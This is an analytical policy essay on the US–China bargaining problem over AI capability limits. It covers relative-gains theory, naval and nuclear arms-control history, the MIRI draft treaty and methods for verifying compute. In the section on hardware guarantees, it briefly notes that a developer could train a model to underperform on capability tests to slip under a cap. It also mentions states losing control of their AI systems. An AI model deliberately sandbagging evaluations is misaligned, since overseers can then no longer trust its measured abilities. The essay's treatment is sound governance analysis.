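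The design is good at separating unequal gains from fear of cheating, but worse at identifying a government's motive. A European government that protects its telephone-equipment makers because they employ voters behaves much like one that protects them to guard its relative power.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined three American decisions about Japanese industry, made when Japan seemed to be overtaking the United States in advanced technology. The two countries had agreed to develop a fighter aircraft, the FSX, based on the American F-16. After critics warned that Japan would use the project to build up its own aerospace industry, the administration of George H. W. Bush reopened the terms in 1989. It restricted some of the software and secured about 40% of the production work for American firms. The United States also pressed Japan to let American satellite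 makers compete for government orders. It considered helping American firms compete in high-definition television but decided not to. Mastanduno found that officials argued about relative gains in all three cases, but policy clearly followed those arguments only in the first two.

The fighter case is the most useful of the three for drafting an AI limit. Japan was an ally that depended on American protection, yet Washington still minded that Japan would gain more. It demanded a better split rather than cancelling the project, as the formula predicts for a state whose k is high enough to reject the first offer but low enough to accept the second.

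Large-scale trade data support the same conclusion. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found freer trade within military alliances than across them, as one would expect if states worry about enriching a possible enemy. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, doubted that earlier studies had shown states seeking relative gains for security. He also noted that refusing to cooperate with a rival can turn it into a worse threat, a risk the formula leaves out.

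Experiments let researchers vary the gap in gains and hold the rest constant. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* reports a survey of 1,733 Americans in August 2018. Some of them read that removing import limits would benefit both Americans and Chinese, and half of that group also read that the Chinese would gain significantly more. The extra sentence lowered support for removing the limits by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. When the partner was an unnamed "Country X", support fell by 0.29 points, which could be due to chance. Other respondents considered new import limits that would help Americans and hurt foreigners. Their reluctance to hurt foreigners, even Chinese ones, offset the appeal of a relative gain.

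These respondents disliked falling behind more than they liked pushing a rival down. Grieco's formula gives the two equal weight, although he wrote that gaps in the rival's favour matter more. If leaders think as the respondents did, a limit that lets the rival catch up is a bigger problem for a drafter than one that fails to hold the rival back.

Concern about relative gains also depends on who the rival is. David Rousseau asked students at four American universities, and members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. They were more willing to support it if the other country was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons, but the agreement was about trade, and China and Japan were the economic competitors. Rousseau concluded in *Motivations for Choice*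 (2002) that concern about relative gains varies with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the context.

Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim kept a trade deal's effect on American jobs constant and varied whether the trading partner gained or lost jobs. Across the whole sample, this made no difference to support for the deal. But people who saw trade as a zero-sum contest, or who favoured dominance by some groups over others, were more likely to oppose a deal that also helped the partner.

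*Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics* (Mulford and Berejikian, 2002) reports two Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which the ratio between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the difference between them. A negotiator may therefore still meet resistance to a deal that keeps the difference between two countries' chip counts constant but changes the ratio.

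The experiments tested ordinary people, mostly on trade, and none tested heads of government making decisions about weapons. In both the experiments and the case studies, k is above zero and varies a great deal. The experiments don't support the idea that states always refuse to let a rival gain more.

### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

By Powell's reasoning, how much relative gains in AI matter depends on what a lead of a few months would allow one state to do to another. Washington could let China catch up by three months with little worry if such a lead would allow little, but if it would allow lasting dominance, three months could be worth more than anything an agreement offers.

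The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, reports that American officials had come to think that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, would give its country a "decisive strategic advantage". The usual argument is that the first AGI would do the work of thousands of AI researchers, so its owner would improve its models faster than anyone else. The lead would then widen, and the leader would turn it into weapons, wealth and cyber power before its rival could respond. The article criticizes this belief and cites critics who doubt that simply adding more AI researchers would produce such rapid progress.

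Brundage and Werner (2025) write in *America First Meets Safety First* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the United States to be the only country with very advanced AI. They think this is unrealistic, because China has enough skilled engineers and export controls only delay its access to computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power also improves performance by much less than tenfold, so the leader cannot count on outspending its rival forever.

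In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued for a US lead in AI as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that argument, the lead is valuable but not necessarily decisive.

Relative gains matter more when a lead lasts long enough for its owner to exploit it. If the lead is six to eight months and an advance takes three years to reach the armed forces, the leader has little chance to use it before the rival has something similar. A new method for breaking into computer networks might be ready in days. So k should be higher for a limit on AI hacking skills than for one on AI that designs better tanks. The record of quick catching-up supports Brundage and Werner, but it comes from a period when AI systems could not run their own research, and past gaps will be a poor guide if that changes.

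Nuclear weapons set another limit on what a lead could achieve. Fearon makes this case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI would not enable a state to reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a strike, or to defend perfectly against its missiles. The attacker could not test such a complex operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off the network. Even a state with an enormous economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

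If Fearon is right that an AI lead does not threaten a great power's survival, k should be well below the level that rules out every unequal deal. His argument is easier to accept for Russia than for China, which has a smaller arsenal. But even if an AI lead could never enable the United States to conquer China, an American or Chinese lead might still decide a war over Taiwan.

However, leaders act on what they believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that a government could attack its rival's AI programme out of fear that the rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if that fear was unfounded. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is especially dangerous because states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. If a negotiator believes that no lead could be decisive but the president believes one could, the president's k is the one that counts.

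### When the danger strikes both sides

Some of the worst outcomes would favour no one. Brundage and Werner observe that both countries want the human race to survive, but that their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power in outcomes between the extremes.

A shared danger raises the value of an agreement to both sides. If the 6 and 10 deal also prevented a disaster that each state valued at 20 units, the gains would become 26 and 30. The gap would still be 4, but Washington would accept the deal at any k up to 6.5 instead of 1.5.

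The danger of AI can also reduce the payoff from racing, but only if the winner suffers too. In a Stag Hunt, mutual restraint might be worth 4 to each state, while a state that races alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 1. A state that cares only about its own gain will prefer restraint. But under Grieco's formula, where k measures a state's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs, racing alone is worth 3 + 2k, so a state with k above 0.5 will race. If the racer instead loses control of its system and both states end up with 0, racing alone is worth 0 at any k, and even a government that cares intensely about its relative position has no reason to try it.

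A government may accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still think its own laboratories would handle it better than its rival's. That belief puts it back in the 3 and 1 case. Each government therefore has to believe that its own side could lose control of AI, and soon enough to outweigh the benefits of winning. It is not enough for both to say they fear losing control. Brundage and Werner take Trump's remark that AI might be "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he sees the risk, but his praise for the technology in Shenzhen suggests otherwise.

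Misuse by terrorists is a more promising basis for agreement because a government can fear it even if it trusts its own laboratories. Fearon thinks the main threat from AGI is that it would help individuals and small groups build biological and chemical weapons. A rule against releasing models that can do this would protect both countries, although the country whose companies publish more of their models would give up more.

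### What a government's actions reveal

Every deal a government accepts or refuses puts a limit on its k. If Washington signed the 6 and 10 agreement, its k could be at most 1.5. If it refused the 7 and 9 agreement, its k would have to be above 3.5, provided it agreed with those numbers and expected China to comply.

Policies that hurt a rival also help us estimate k. Suppose American chip controls make the United States lose 1 unit and China lose 5. The formula gives −1 + 4k, so the controls make sense at any k above 0.25. The Cairo Review puts the cost of disruption to the chip industry and its suppliers worldwide at hundreds of billions of dollars. Washington has nevertheless kept the controls through two administrations, so its k is clearly above zero. But a fairly modest k would justify the controls, so we can't conclude from them that Washington would refuse every limit from which China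 gained more.

Evidence from Beijing is thinner. Brundage and Werner judged in April 2025 that China's leaders did not yet see AI as a matter of survival for Communist Party rule. They thought that if the leaders came to see it that way, Beijing could rush to build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts, gather its AI companies behind one national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

| What a government does | Suggested k | Another possible explanation |
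|---|---|---|
| Accepts losses at home in order to slow its rival | High | It fears one particular military use |
| Refuses an unequal deal despite strict inspections | High | It sees little benefit in any deal |
| Starts a crash programme after a rival's advance | High | It expects large profits |
| Rejects a deal but proposes a different split | Moderate | It is haggling |
| Sells its rival advanced chips | Low | Chip companies lobbied for the sales |
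| Shares a safety method that also improves its rival's models | Low | It thinks the rival already has the method |

Speeches are poor evidence of how much a government cares about relative gains, since a leader who talks of winning the AI race may be addressing voters, and one who talks of shared benefits may be trying to lull a rival. Responses to private offers are better evidence. If a government refuses a limit, the other side can propose tighter inspections with the same division of gains, and then a fairer division with the original inspections. A government that resumes talks after the first offer was probably worried about cheating, while one that resumes them only after the second was probably worried about its relative position.

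## Choosing what to limit and how to divide the burden

A state that rejects one split of the gains may accept another, so negotiators drafting a capability limit have to decide what to count and how much of it each state may have. They could count chips, the size of training runs or the abilities of models. They could set an equal ceiling, freeze each state at its current level, cut every state's level by the same proportion, or set a cap higher than anyone has yet reached. They could also avoid dividing anything by giving each state a veto over the others' projects or by having the states build frontier AI together.

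### A leader with 100 units and a follower with 25

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 25, so the leader has four times as much and the gap is 75 units. In this example, both would double their compute every year without an agreement.

Converting this into months of lead requires an assumption about how fast algorithms improve, because better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Suppose this continues, both states learn the new methods at the same time, and each puts all its compute into one model. The follower's effective compute then grows sixfold a year, and it matches the leader's current model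 in about nine months. If only algorithms improved, with no growth in compute, it would need about 15 months.

| Formula | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, after one year | 200 | 50 | 4 to 1 | 150 | 9 months |
| Equal ceiling of 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 to 1 | 0 | None on new models |
| Freeze | 100 | 25 | 4 to 1 | 75 | 15 months |
| Halving | 50 | 12.5 | 4 to 1 | 37.5 | 15 months |
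| Cap of 200, after one year | 200 | 50 | 4 to 1 | 150 | 9 months |
| Cap of 200, after three years | 200 | 200 | 1 to 1 | 0 | None on new models |

An equal ceiling of 25 units removes the lead, because the leader switches off 75 units and the follower switches off none. If the leader may keep using the models it trained earlier, its advantage fades over about 15 months instead of vanishing at once.

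A freeze keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. Neither side gives up any chips, but the follower can no longer catch up in compute.

Halving both sides' totals, from 100 and 25 units to 50 and 12.5, keeps the ratio the same but shrinks the gap from 75 to 37.5. The leader can object that it gave up 50 units while the follower gave up 12.5. The follower may have a stronger objection if a useful training run needs at least 20 units, because the leader could still do two runs at once and the follower could no longer do any.

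A cap of 200 doesn't constrain any country on the day it signs, so it is the easiest of these limits to agree on. But the leader reaches the cap after a year and has to stop, while the follower keeps growing for two more years and draws level. The cap therefore affects the leader in the same way as an equal ceiling, but later.

None of these formulas preserves the ratio, the gap, the months of lead and the expected trend together. The present amounts are the only pair with both a ratio of 4 to 1 and a gap of 75 units, so only the freeze keeps both. But the freeze lengthens the lead from nine months to 15 and cancels the growth both sides expected, which would have widened the gap to 300 units within two years. A formula could preserve all four only if nobody expected compute to grow, and then there would be little reason to limit it.

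Vetoes and joint projects also change relative positions. If the leader needs the follower's consent for its largest training runs, a follower with 25 units has as much say over them as a leader with 100, and it can withhold consent until the leader slows down or shares its technology. In a joint project, the leader might contribute 80 units and the follower 20, and both would use the resulting models. Neither would lead in models, but the leader would still have four times as many units left at home to run them on, 20 to the follower's 5.

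### Why a deal that helps both states can stall

Even if both states prefer both the freeze and the halving to a race, they can fail to agree because the leader wants one and the follower wants the other. An agreement lies on the Pareto frontier if any change that helped one party would hurt another. There are usually many such agreements. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that states' disputes over communications were mostly about which point on this frontier to choose, and that relative power decided the outcome.

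Stephen Krasner found that states created no common regime for broadcasting across borders or photographing other countries from satellites, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. They did agree on how to share the radio spectrum, because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other and no state, however powerful, could prevent that alone.

AI resembles both cases. The leader can train a larger model without the follower's permission, much as a state with a satellite can photograph its neighbour. But the leader can't stop the follower's companies from publishing a model that helps terrorists, so a deal on misuse is again more promising than a general cap on the leader's progress.

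Keohane argued that a state is less likely to cheat a partner it expects to deal with for years. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that the same expectation also gives the state a reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose a state values its preferred version of a deal at 8 units a year, its rival's preferred version at 5, and no deal at 2. If it holds out for a year instead of accepting the rival's version, it loses 3 units. If the rival then gives in, the state gains 3 extra units each year the deal lasts. With a one-year deal, the state can at best break even by waiting. With a 20-year deal, it would gain 60 units if the rival gave in, so waiting a year makes sense if the chance of that is more than one in 20.

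Both sides can reason like this, and the race continues while they wait. Fearon interprets the early Cold War this way. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. Dulles and President Eisenhower thought the arms race was costly but expected Moscow to tire first. An American official who expects the US lead in AI to grow has the same reason to wait today, and so does a Chinese official who expects it to shrink.

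Fearon's broader evidence is only suggestive. He observes that border disputes and civil wars often drag on, while states quickly settle short-term deals such as joint currency interventions. But land and political power are also harder to divide than a currency intervention, which could explain the difference just as well. He acknowledges that it is hard to measure how much leaders value the future.

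His trade examples are more useful to a negotiator. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's negotiating authority from Congress expired. Deadlines the negotiators set themselves had achieved little. A date announced at a US–China summit would likewise be a weak deadline, since the two leaders can always meet again. A shorter first agreement would help, because governments would gain less by holding out.

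Fearon separates this problem from the fear of relative gains. That fear blocks a deal only if the states cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves their relative power, and he complains that realists never explained when such a division would be impossible. The compute example suggests that it may be impossible when states disagree about which measure of power matters. They can preserve their relative power on any one measure, but there may be no division that every side considers neutral.

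### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new battleships. In February 1922, they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. As Scher and colleagues note, the treaty named the ships to scrap, and the naval powers gave up dozens of them.

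Each of the three largest naval powers had reason to think it had conceded a lot. The United States had been building a fleet that could have overtaken Britain's, and it scrapped most of the unfinished ships. It also promised not to add fortifications in Guam or the Philippines. Britain accepted equality with the United States after more than a century as the leading naval power.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Many Japanese officers cared intensely about it because they believed they needed 70% to defeat an American fleet worn down by crossing the Pacific. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure because Japan could not afford a building race against the United States, and because the freeze on fortifications made an American attack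 harder. American codebreakers had also read Japan's instructions to its delegation, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60% and had no reason to offer more.

The treaty therefore left Japan better off than a building race would have, but well short of what its officers thought they needed in a war. Opponents of the treaty kept pointing to that shortfall.

The Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies began to compete in cruisers. The 1930 London treaty extended the limits. It gave Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but about 60% in heavy cruisers, which caused an uproar in Tokyo. The United States had not built all the ships it was allowed, so Japan's fleet was stronger relative to the American one than the ratio implied. In 1934, Congress authorised the navy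 to build up to the treaty limits. That December, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded an equal ceiling and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936 when the others refused. The limits on Japan expired at the end of that year.

The unequal ratio was only one cause of Japan's withdrawal. By 1934, Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and a government bent on expansion might have abandoned a 70% limit too. But the 5:5:3 ratio gave the treaty's opponents a grievance that anyone could understand. A formula that publicly and permanently assigned China a lower number would put it in Japan's position. Even so, the battleship limits held for about 15 years, which suggests that a weaker state will accept a lower number if it expects to do worse in a race.

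### SALT I and the demand for equal numbers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a treaty on missile defences and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles, both signed in May 1972. The five-year agreement roughly froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes) from which the United States and the Soviet Union could fire long-range missiles.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
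|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Total, if a side built all its submarine launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The totals are lower than the sums because each side could reach its submarine maximum only by retiring older launchers. The Soviet total was 38% higher than the American one.

President Nixon could accept this because the agreement did not count bombers or warheads. The United States had far more long-range bombers and had begun to put several separately targeted warheads on each missile. The freeze also helped Washington because the Soviet Union was adding launchers every year, while the United States had no plans to build more soon. Soviet negotiators thought they had made concessions too, since they had left out American aircraft based in Europe that could reach Soviet territory and had failed to win a formal allowance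 for British and French missiles.

Fearon concludes that in SALT I, deciding which missiles to count and at what relative levels was harder than verification. The two sides could already count launchers by satellite.

Many senators focused only on the lower American number. In 1972, Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, attached a statement to the Senate's approval asking that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. In Vladivostok in 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the limits equal and would have lowered the main ceiling to 2,250. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 launchers and bombers to comply.

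Critics still objected after the limits were made equal, because the Soviet Union could keep 308 very large missiles and the United States could have none. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never ratified the treaty. Even so, both countries stayed broadly within its limits until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. They had also kept to the 1972 agreement after it expired in 1977.

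So the unequal deal came into force and the equal one did not, though more because of the invasion than because of the numbers. Fearon's argument helps explain why the Senate was willing to accept the unequal deal, which was due to last only five years. Unequal AI limits are probably easier to accept in a short-term agreement that leaves out something the disadvantaged state is good at. That state's legislators are still likely to demand equality in the next agreement.

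### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published the full text of a possible treaty. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental tasks, until it is safe to do so. Their main tool is an equal ceiling on training, set below what the leading companies already do.

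| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 15 times as much. The draft would also prohibit research into better training methods and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility.

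Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States and China could both keep running their existing models, so American companies would still have the better ones for as long as the bans on training and research held. But the United States would give up the chance to turn a lead of months into a larger one.

A less conspicuous clause might hurt the United States more. The draft includes a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between members, which would undo the American controls on selling advanced chips to China. If China could buy freely, the seven-to-one American advantage in compute would shrink. Exports of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both powers, so the United States could still block them. China would therefore get more chips but no assured way to make its own, and its models would stay behind. China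 would also have to open its chip factories to monitoring, and the two powers could agree to cap production.

Scher and colleagues answer the American objection by arguing that racing is worse, because even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it. This argument will persuade only a president who thinks that American laboratories could lose control of their own AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to sign in 2025, and sketch a gradual route that starts with declarations and advance notice of large training runs.

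The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. At first they would be its only members, and Russia would have no vote unless they invited it to join. Every decision would need both votes, and each could veto the technical staff. Mutual vetoes favour whichever state likes the existing rules. Neither power could relax the ban alone, which protects the more cautious one. The head of the technical staff could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. If algorithms kept improving despite the research ban, the state with the better algorithms would gain from a fixed threshold and could block any lasting reduction.

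### Balance of power guarantees

A different approach would build compliance into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or block forbidden work. States could use such chips to offer "balance of power guarantees", which are assurances that no major state will get too far ahead through AI. The paper lists seven versions, and each leaves some way for one state to pull ahead.

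| Limit | What could still shift the balance |
|---|---|
| Inputs to training, such as total FLOP | Better algorithms |
| Total compute in data centres | Better algorithms |
| Measured abilities of models | Running more copies of an equally good model |
| Shared access to the best models | Having more compute to run them |
| Mutual vetoes | How hard each state bargains with its veto |
| One joint project | Secret work outside the project |
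| Size of armed forces | AI advantages that need no new weapons, such as hacking |

The first version shows a general problem, which is that limiting one use of compute can leave the leader ahead in others. In the example of 100 and 25 units, suppose both states may use at most 10 units for training. Their largest models would be the same size, but the leader would have 90 units left over and the follower 15, a ratio of 6 to 1. Aarne and Petrie warn that the leader could use its spare compute to run more AI research assistants, so its advantage could keep growing. Adding a cap on total compute would slow this growth, and states could check compliance with that cap by tracking chip production, without the special processors.

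A cap on what models can do would target the advantage more directly, but it would be much harder to enforce because a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests.

A crude version of the veto could require each side's chips to have a regularly renewed licence from the other, so that either could shut down much of the other's AI. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this power often. Its purpose would be to give the state that is behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share. Both states would be permanently vulnerable to a shutdown, but the leader would have more compute at stake.

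Aarne and Petrie concede that the leading state would lose most under balance of power guarantees, which they call "a big ask". They think a leading state would prefer to offer sovereignty guarantees, which would let it pull ahead as long as it promised not to threaten other states' survival. It might agree, for example, not to develop defences that could stop a nuclear attack. This would suit Russia, with its large arsenal, better than China. But by the time someone invents a threatening technology that the negotiators did not foresee, the states that are behind may be too weak to renegotiate. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect those states to press for a balance of power guarantee early, while they still have leverage.

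They describe both kinds of guarantee as radical and speculative, but argue that something like them may be necessary if rapid AI progress would otherwise push states into a catastrophic conflict. That argument is strongest if AI starts to accelerate AI research and a lead in AI becomes long enough to exploit.

### Signs that a formula is failing

Parties to an agreement often shift their effort to whatever it does not count. The navies built cruisers after 1922, and after 1972 both superpowers added thousands of warheads without adding launchers. Under a cap on training runs, the parties would similarly spend much more on research staff, further training of old models, or compute for running models. The MIRI draft limits further training separately. Drafters can ask each government's experts in advance how they would gain an advantage without breaking the agreement, then decide which of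 those methods to restrict.

A second warning would be small models that perform as well as large ones used to. Scher and colleagues would have the technical staff test models trained below the banned level of compute to see what a given amount of compute can now achieve. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that could stay undeclared, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for two years, the same chips could then train an equally capable model in about 81 days. The threshold would no longer keep dangerous training inside monitored buildings, even if every party had complied.

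Relative power can also shift under a treaty when a state that is below its limit builds up to it. The American navy spent years below its limits, and its decision to build up to them changed Japan's prospects even though the treaty had not changed. A high cap on compute would create the same problem if one state reached it early and another then announced a large programme to catch up. Negotiators could make such shifts more gradual by limiting how much each state may add in a year.

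Domestic politics may give the earliest warning that an agreement is in trouble. Japanese officers attacked the 5:5:3 naval ratio for more than a decade before their government left the treaty, and the US Senate objected to the SALT I ceilings within months. When legislators or generals start citing a single number from the agreement as proof of humiliation, negotiators still have time to offer a different measure or a fairer-looking number in the next round.

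## Verifying compliance without exposing too much

A fair division of the burden does little good if neither government can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Inspections would help, but an inspector who can prove that a data centre is not training a banned model may also learn how to copy the permitted models or cut off the building's power. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it does not plan to cheat.

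### How inspections can prevent a deal

Rival states rarely agree to stop arms races, even though stopping would save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is what inspectors would learn besides whether a state is cheating. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could reassure its rival by letting inspectors go anywhere.

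In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, the watching state either offers terms or takes costly action, such as attacking or building more weapons of its own. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the terms and whether to arm. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, it complies when:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

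p is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and d is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

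Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and c is 2. If arming has a one-in-ten chance of success per period, cheating is worth 8 units and the watching state must detect at least 33% of attempts. If the chance is one in five, cheating is worth 18 units and the state must detect at least 88%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the transparency requirement.

The security requirement sets a maximum level of detection, because the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal. Suppose every ten percentage points of detection gave that state an advantage worth 2 units, and it would break the deal if its advantage exceeded 10 units. The inspected state could then safely allow detection of up to 50%.

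| Case | Detection needed | Detection the inspected state can allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arming | 33% | 50% | Yes |
| Fast arming | 88% | 50% | No |
| Fast arming, with inspections that reveal half as much | 88% | 100% | Yes |

The table uses the same security limit for slow and fast arming, although faster arming lowers it in the full model. If spies and satellites alone could detect 33% of attempts, the states in the first row would not need inspections.

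In the model, two states always reach a deal if inspections reveal nothing useful to the other side, however tempting it is to cheat. This is too optimistic for AI because the model leaves out relative gains. It requires only that a deal leave the states something to share, no matter how they divide it.

### What happened in earlier arms races

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials generally took the obstruction as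 evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is hard to establish, because Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone. But the recordings are good evidence that a state can obstruct inspectors when it has no banned weapons to hide.

Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build and spies could count them. Aircraft factories and conscripts were harder to monitor because they also had civilian uses. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

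During the Cold War, satellites let the superpowers count missile silos for SALT I, but the smaller missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were on mobile launchers, which made them harder to count. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. It later suggested monitoring a single production site with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it, and the two sides reached a deal.

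These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much arming the trade-off caused. The cases show that officials worried about what inspectors would see. It is less clear whether this worry decided the outcome, since the interwar powers also disagreed about how strong Germany should be.

### What AI inspections would prove and reveal

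Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when a capability is small, quick to deploy, similar to civilian technology and located near other secrets. AI fits this description closely enough to worry a negotiator. But companies own most American data centres, so many of them contain fewer military secrets than a weapons factory would.

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Who is more exposed |
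|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of data centres | Which sites a state admits to having | Targets for sabotage, including sites with military users | Probably China |
| Chip counts | How much compute is at those sites | Total capacity and the success of smuggling | Probably China |
| Training records | Whether declared runs stayed within the limit | Model designs, data and training methods | The United States |
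| On-site inspections | Whether the chips and wiring match the declaration | Security weaknesses and some of the customers | The United States for company secrets, China for state secrets |

Declarations would expose China more than the United States because outsiders know less about Chinese data centres. But the declarations would also give Beijing a list of American targets. A chip count would show Washington how many chips smugglers had brought into China, and so how well American export controls were working.

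Training records show which chips a developer used, for how long and for what purpose. A company could falsify them, so an inspector might rerun part of the training and check that the result matches. The inspector would need the code, the data and saved copies of the model, which is most of what a rival would need to reproduce the model. The United States has more to lose from these inspections while its models are ahead, although a Chinese laboratory with a cheaper training method would also want to protect that method.

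On-site inspectors could count chips, check cables and install cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. But inspectors would then know the building well enough to disable it.

Each verification method exposes either the United States or China more than the other, but negotiators could combine methods. For example, China might accept a full count of its chips in exchange for limited access to American training records.

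They could also choose a blunter limit that is easier to check. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell civilian trucks from military ones. An AI equivalent would be to switch off whole data centres. An inspector can confirm that a building is drawing no power without seeing any code, but the building then does no civilian work either. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for states that want to limit a military technology but keep its civilian benefits.

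### How ready the technology is

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judges that states cannot yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. It finds that states can already verify that they are pooling resources for a common project. Rules on AI weapons have the worst prospects, with verification rated "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years. A precise version of the US–China understanding on human involvement in military action would also be hard to verify.

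Their main design for data centres works in three steps:

1. As a data centre works, its hardware produces a short code called a cryptographic commitment. The code fixes what the data was without revealing it.
2. The owner later sends the real data to a neutral data centre, which the two states have built and inspected together. The centre checks that the data matches the code.
3. The centre tests whether the work followed the rules and tells the other state only the result.

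Some leading AI chips already have a feature that could produce these codes. But nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's chips and Washington would have to trust Huawei's. Simpler devices could instead go on the network cables. Older factories could make these devices, and the two states could build them together.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for MIRI, the group behind the 2025 draft treaty. Most of the methods they examined needed years of research, but physical access could often make up for missing technology.

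| Tool | Readiness | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Available now | Inspectors must enter the site |
| Restricting data links between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors must check the wiring |
| Security features in existing chips | On some leading chips | They may not withstand a major intelligence agency |
| Devices on network cables | Perhaps months to develop | Nobody knows the cost or time needed at scale |
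| Secure processors added to AI chips | Under two years for one design, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate | They must resist tampering by a state |
| Neutral data centre | Needs further research | It must keep secrets from the states that run it |

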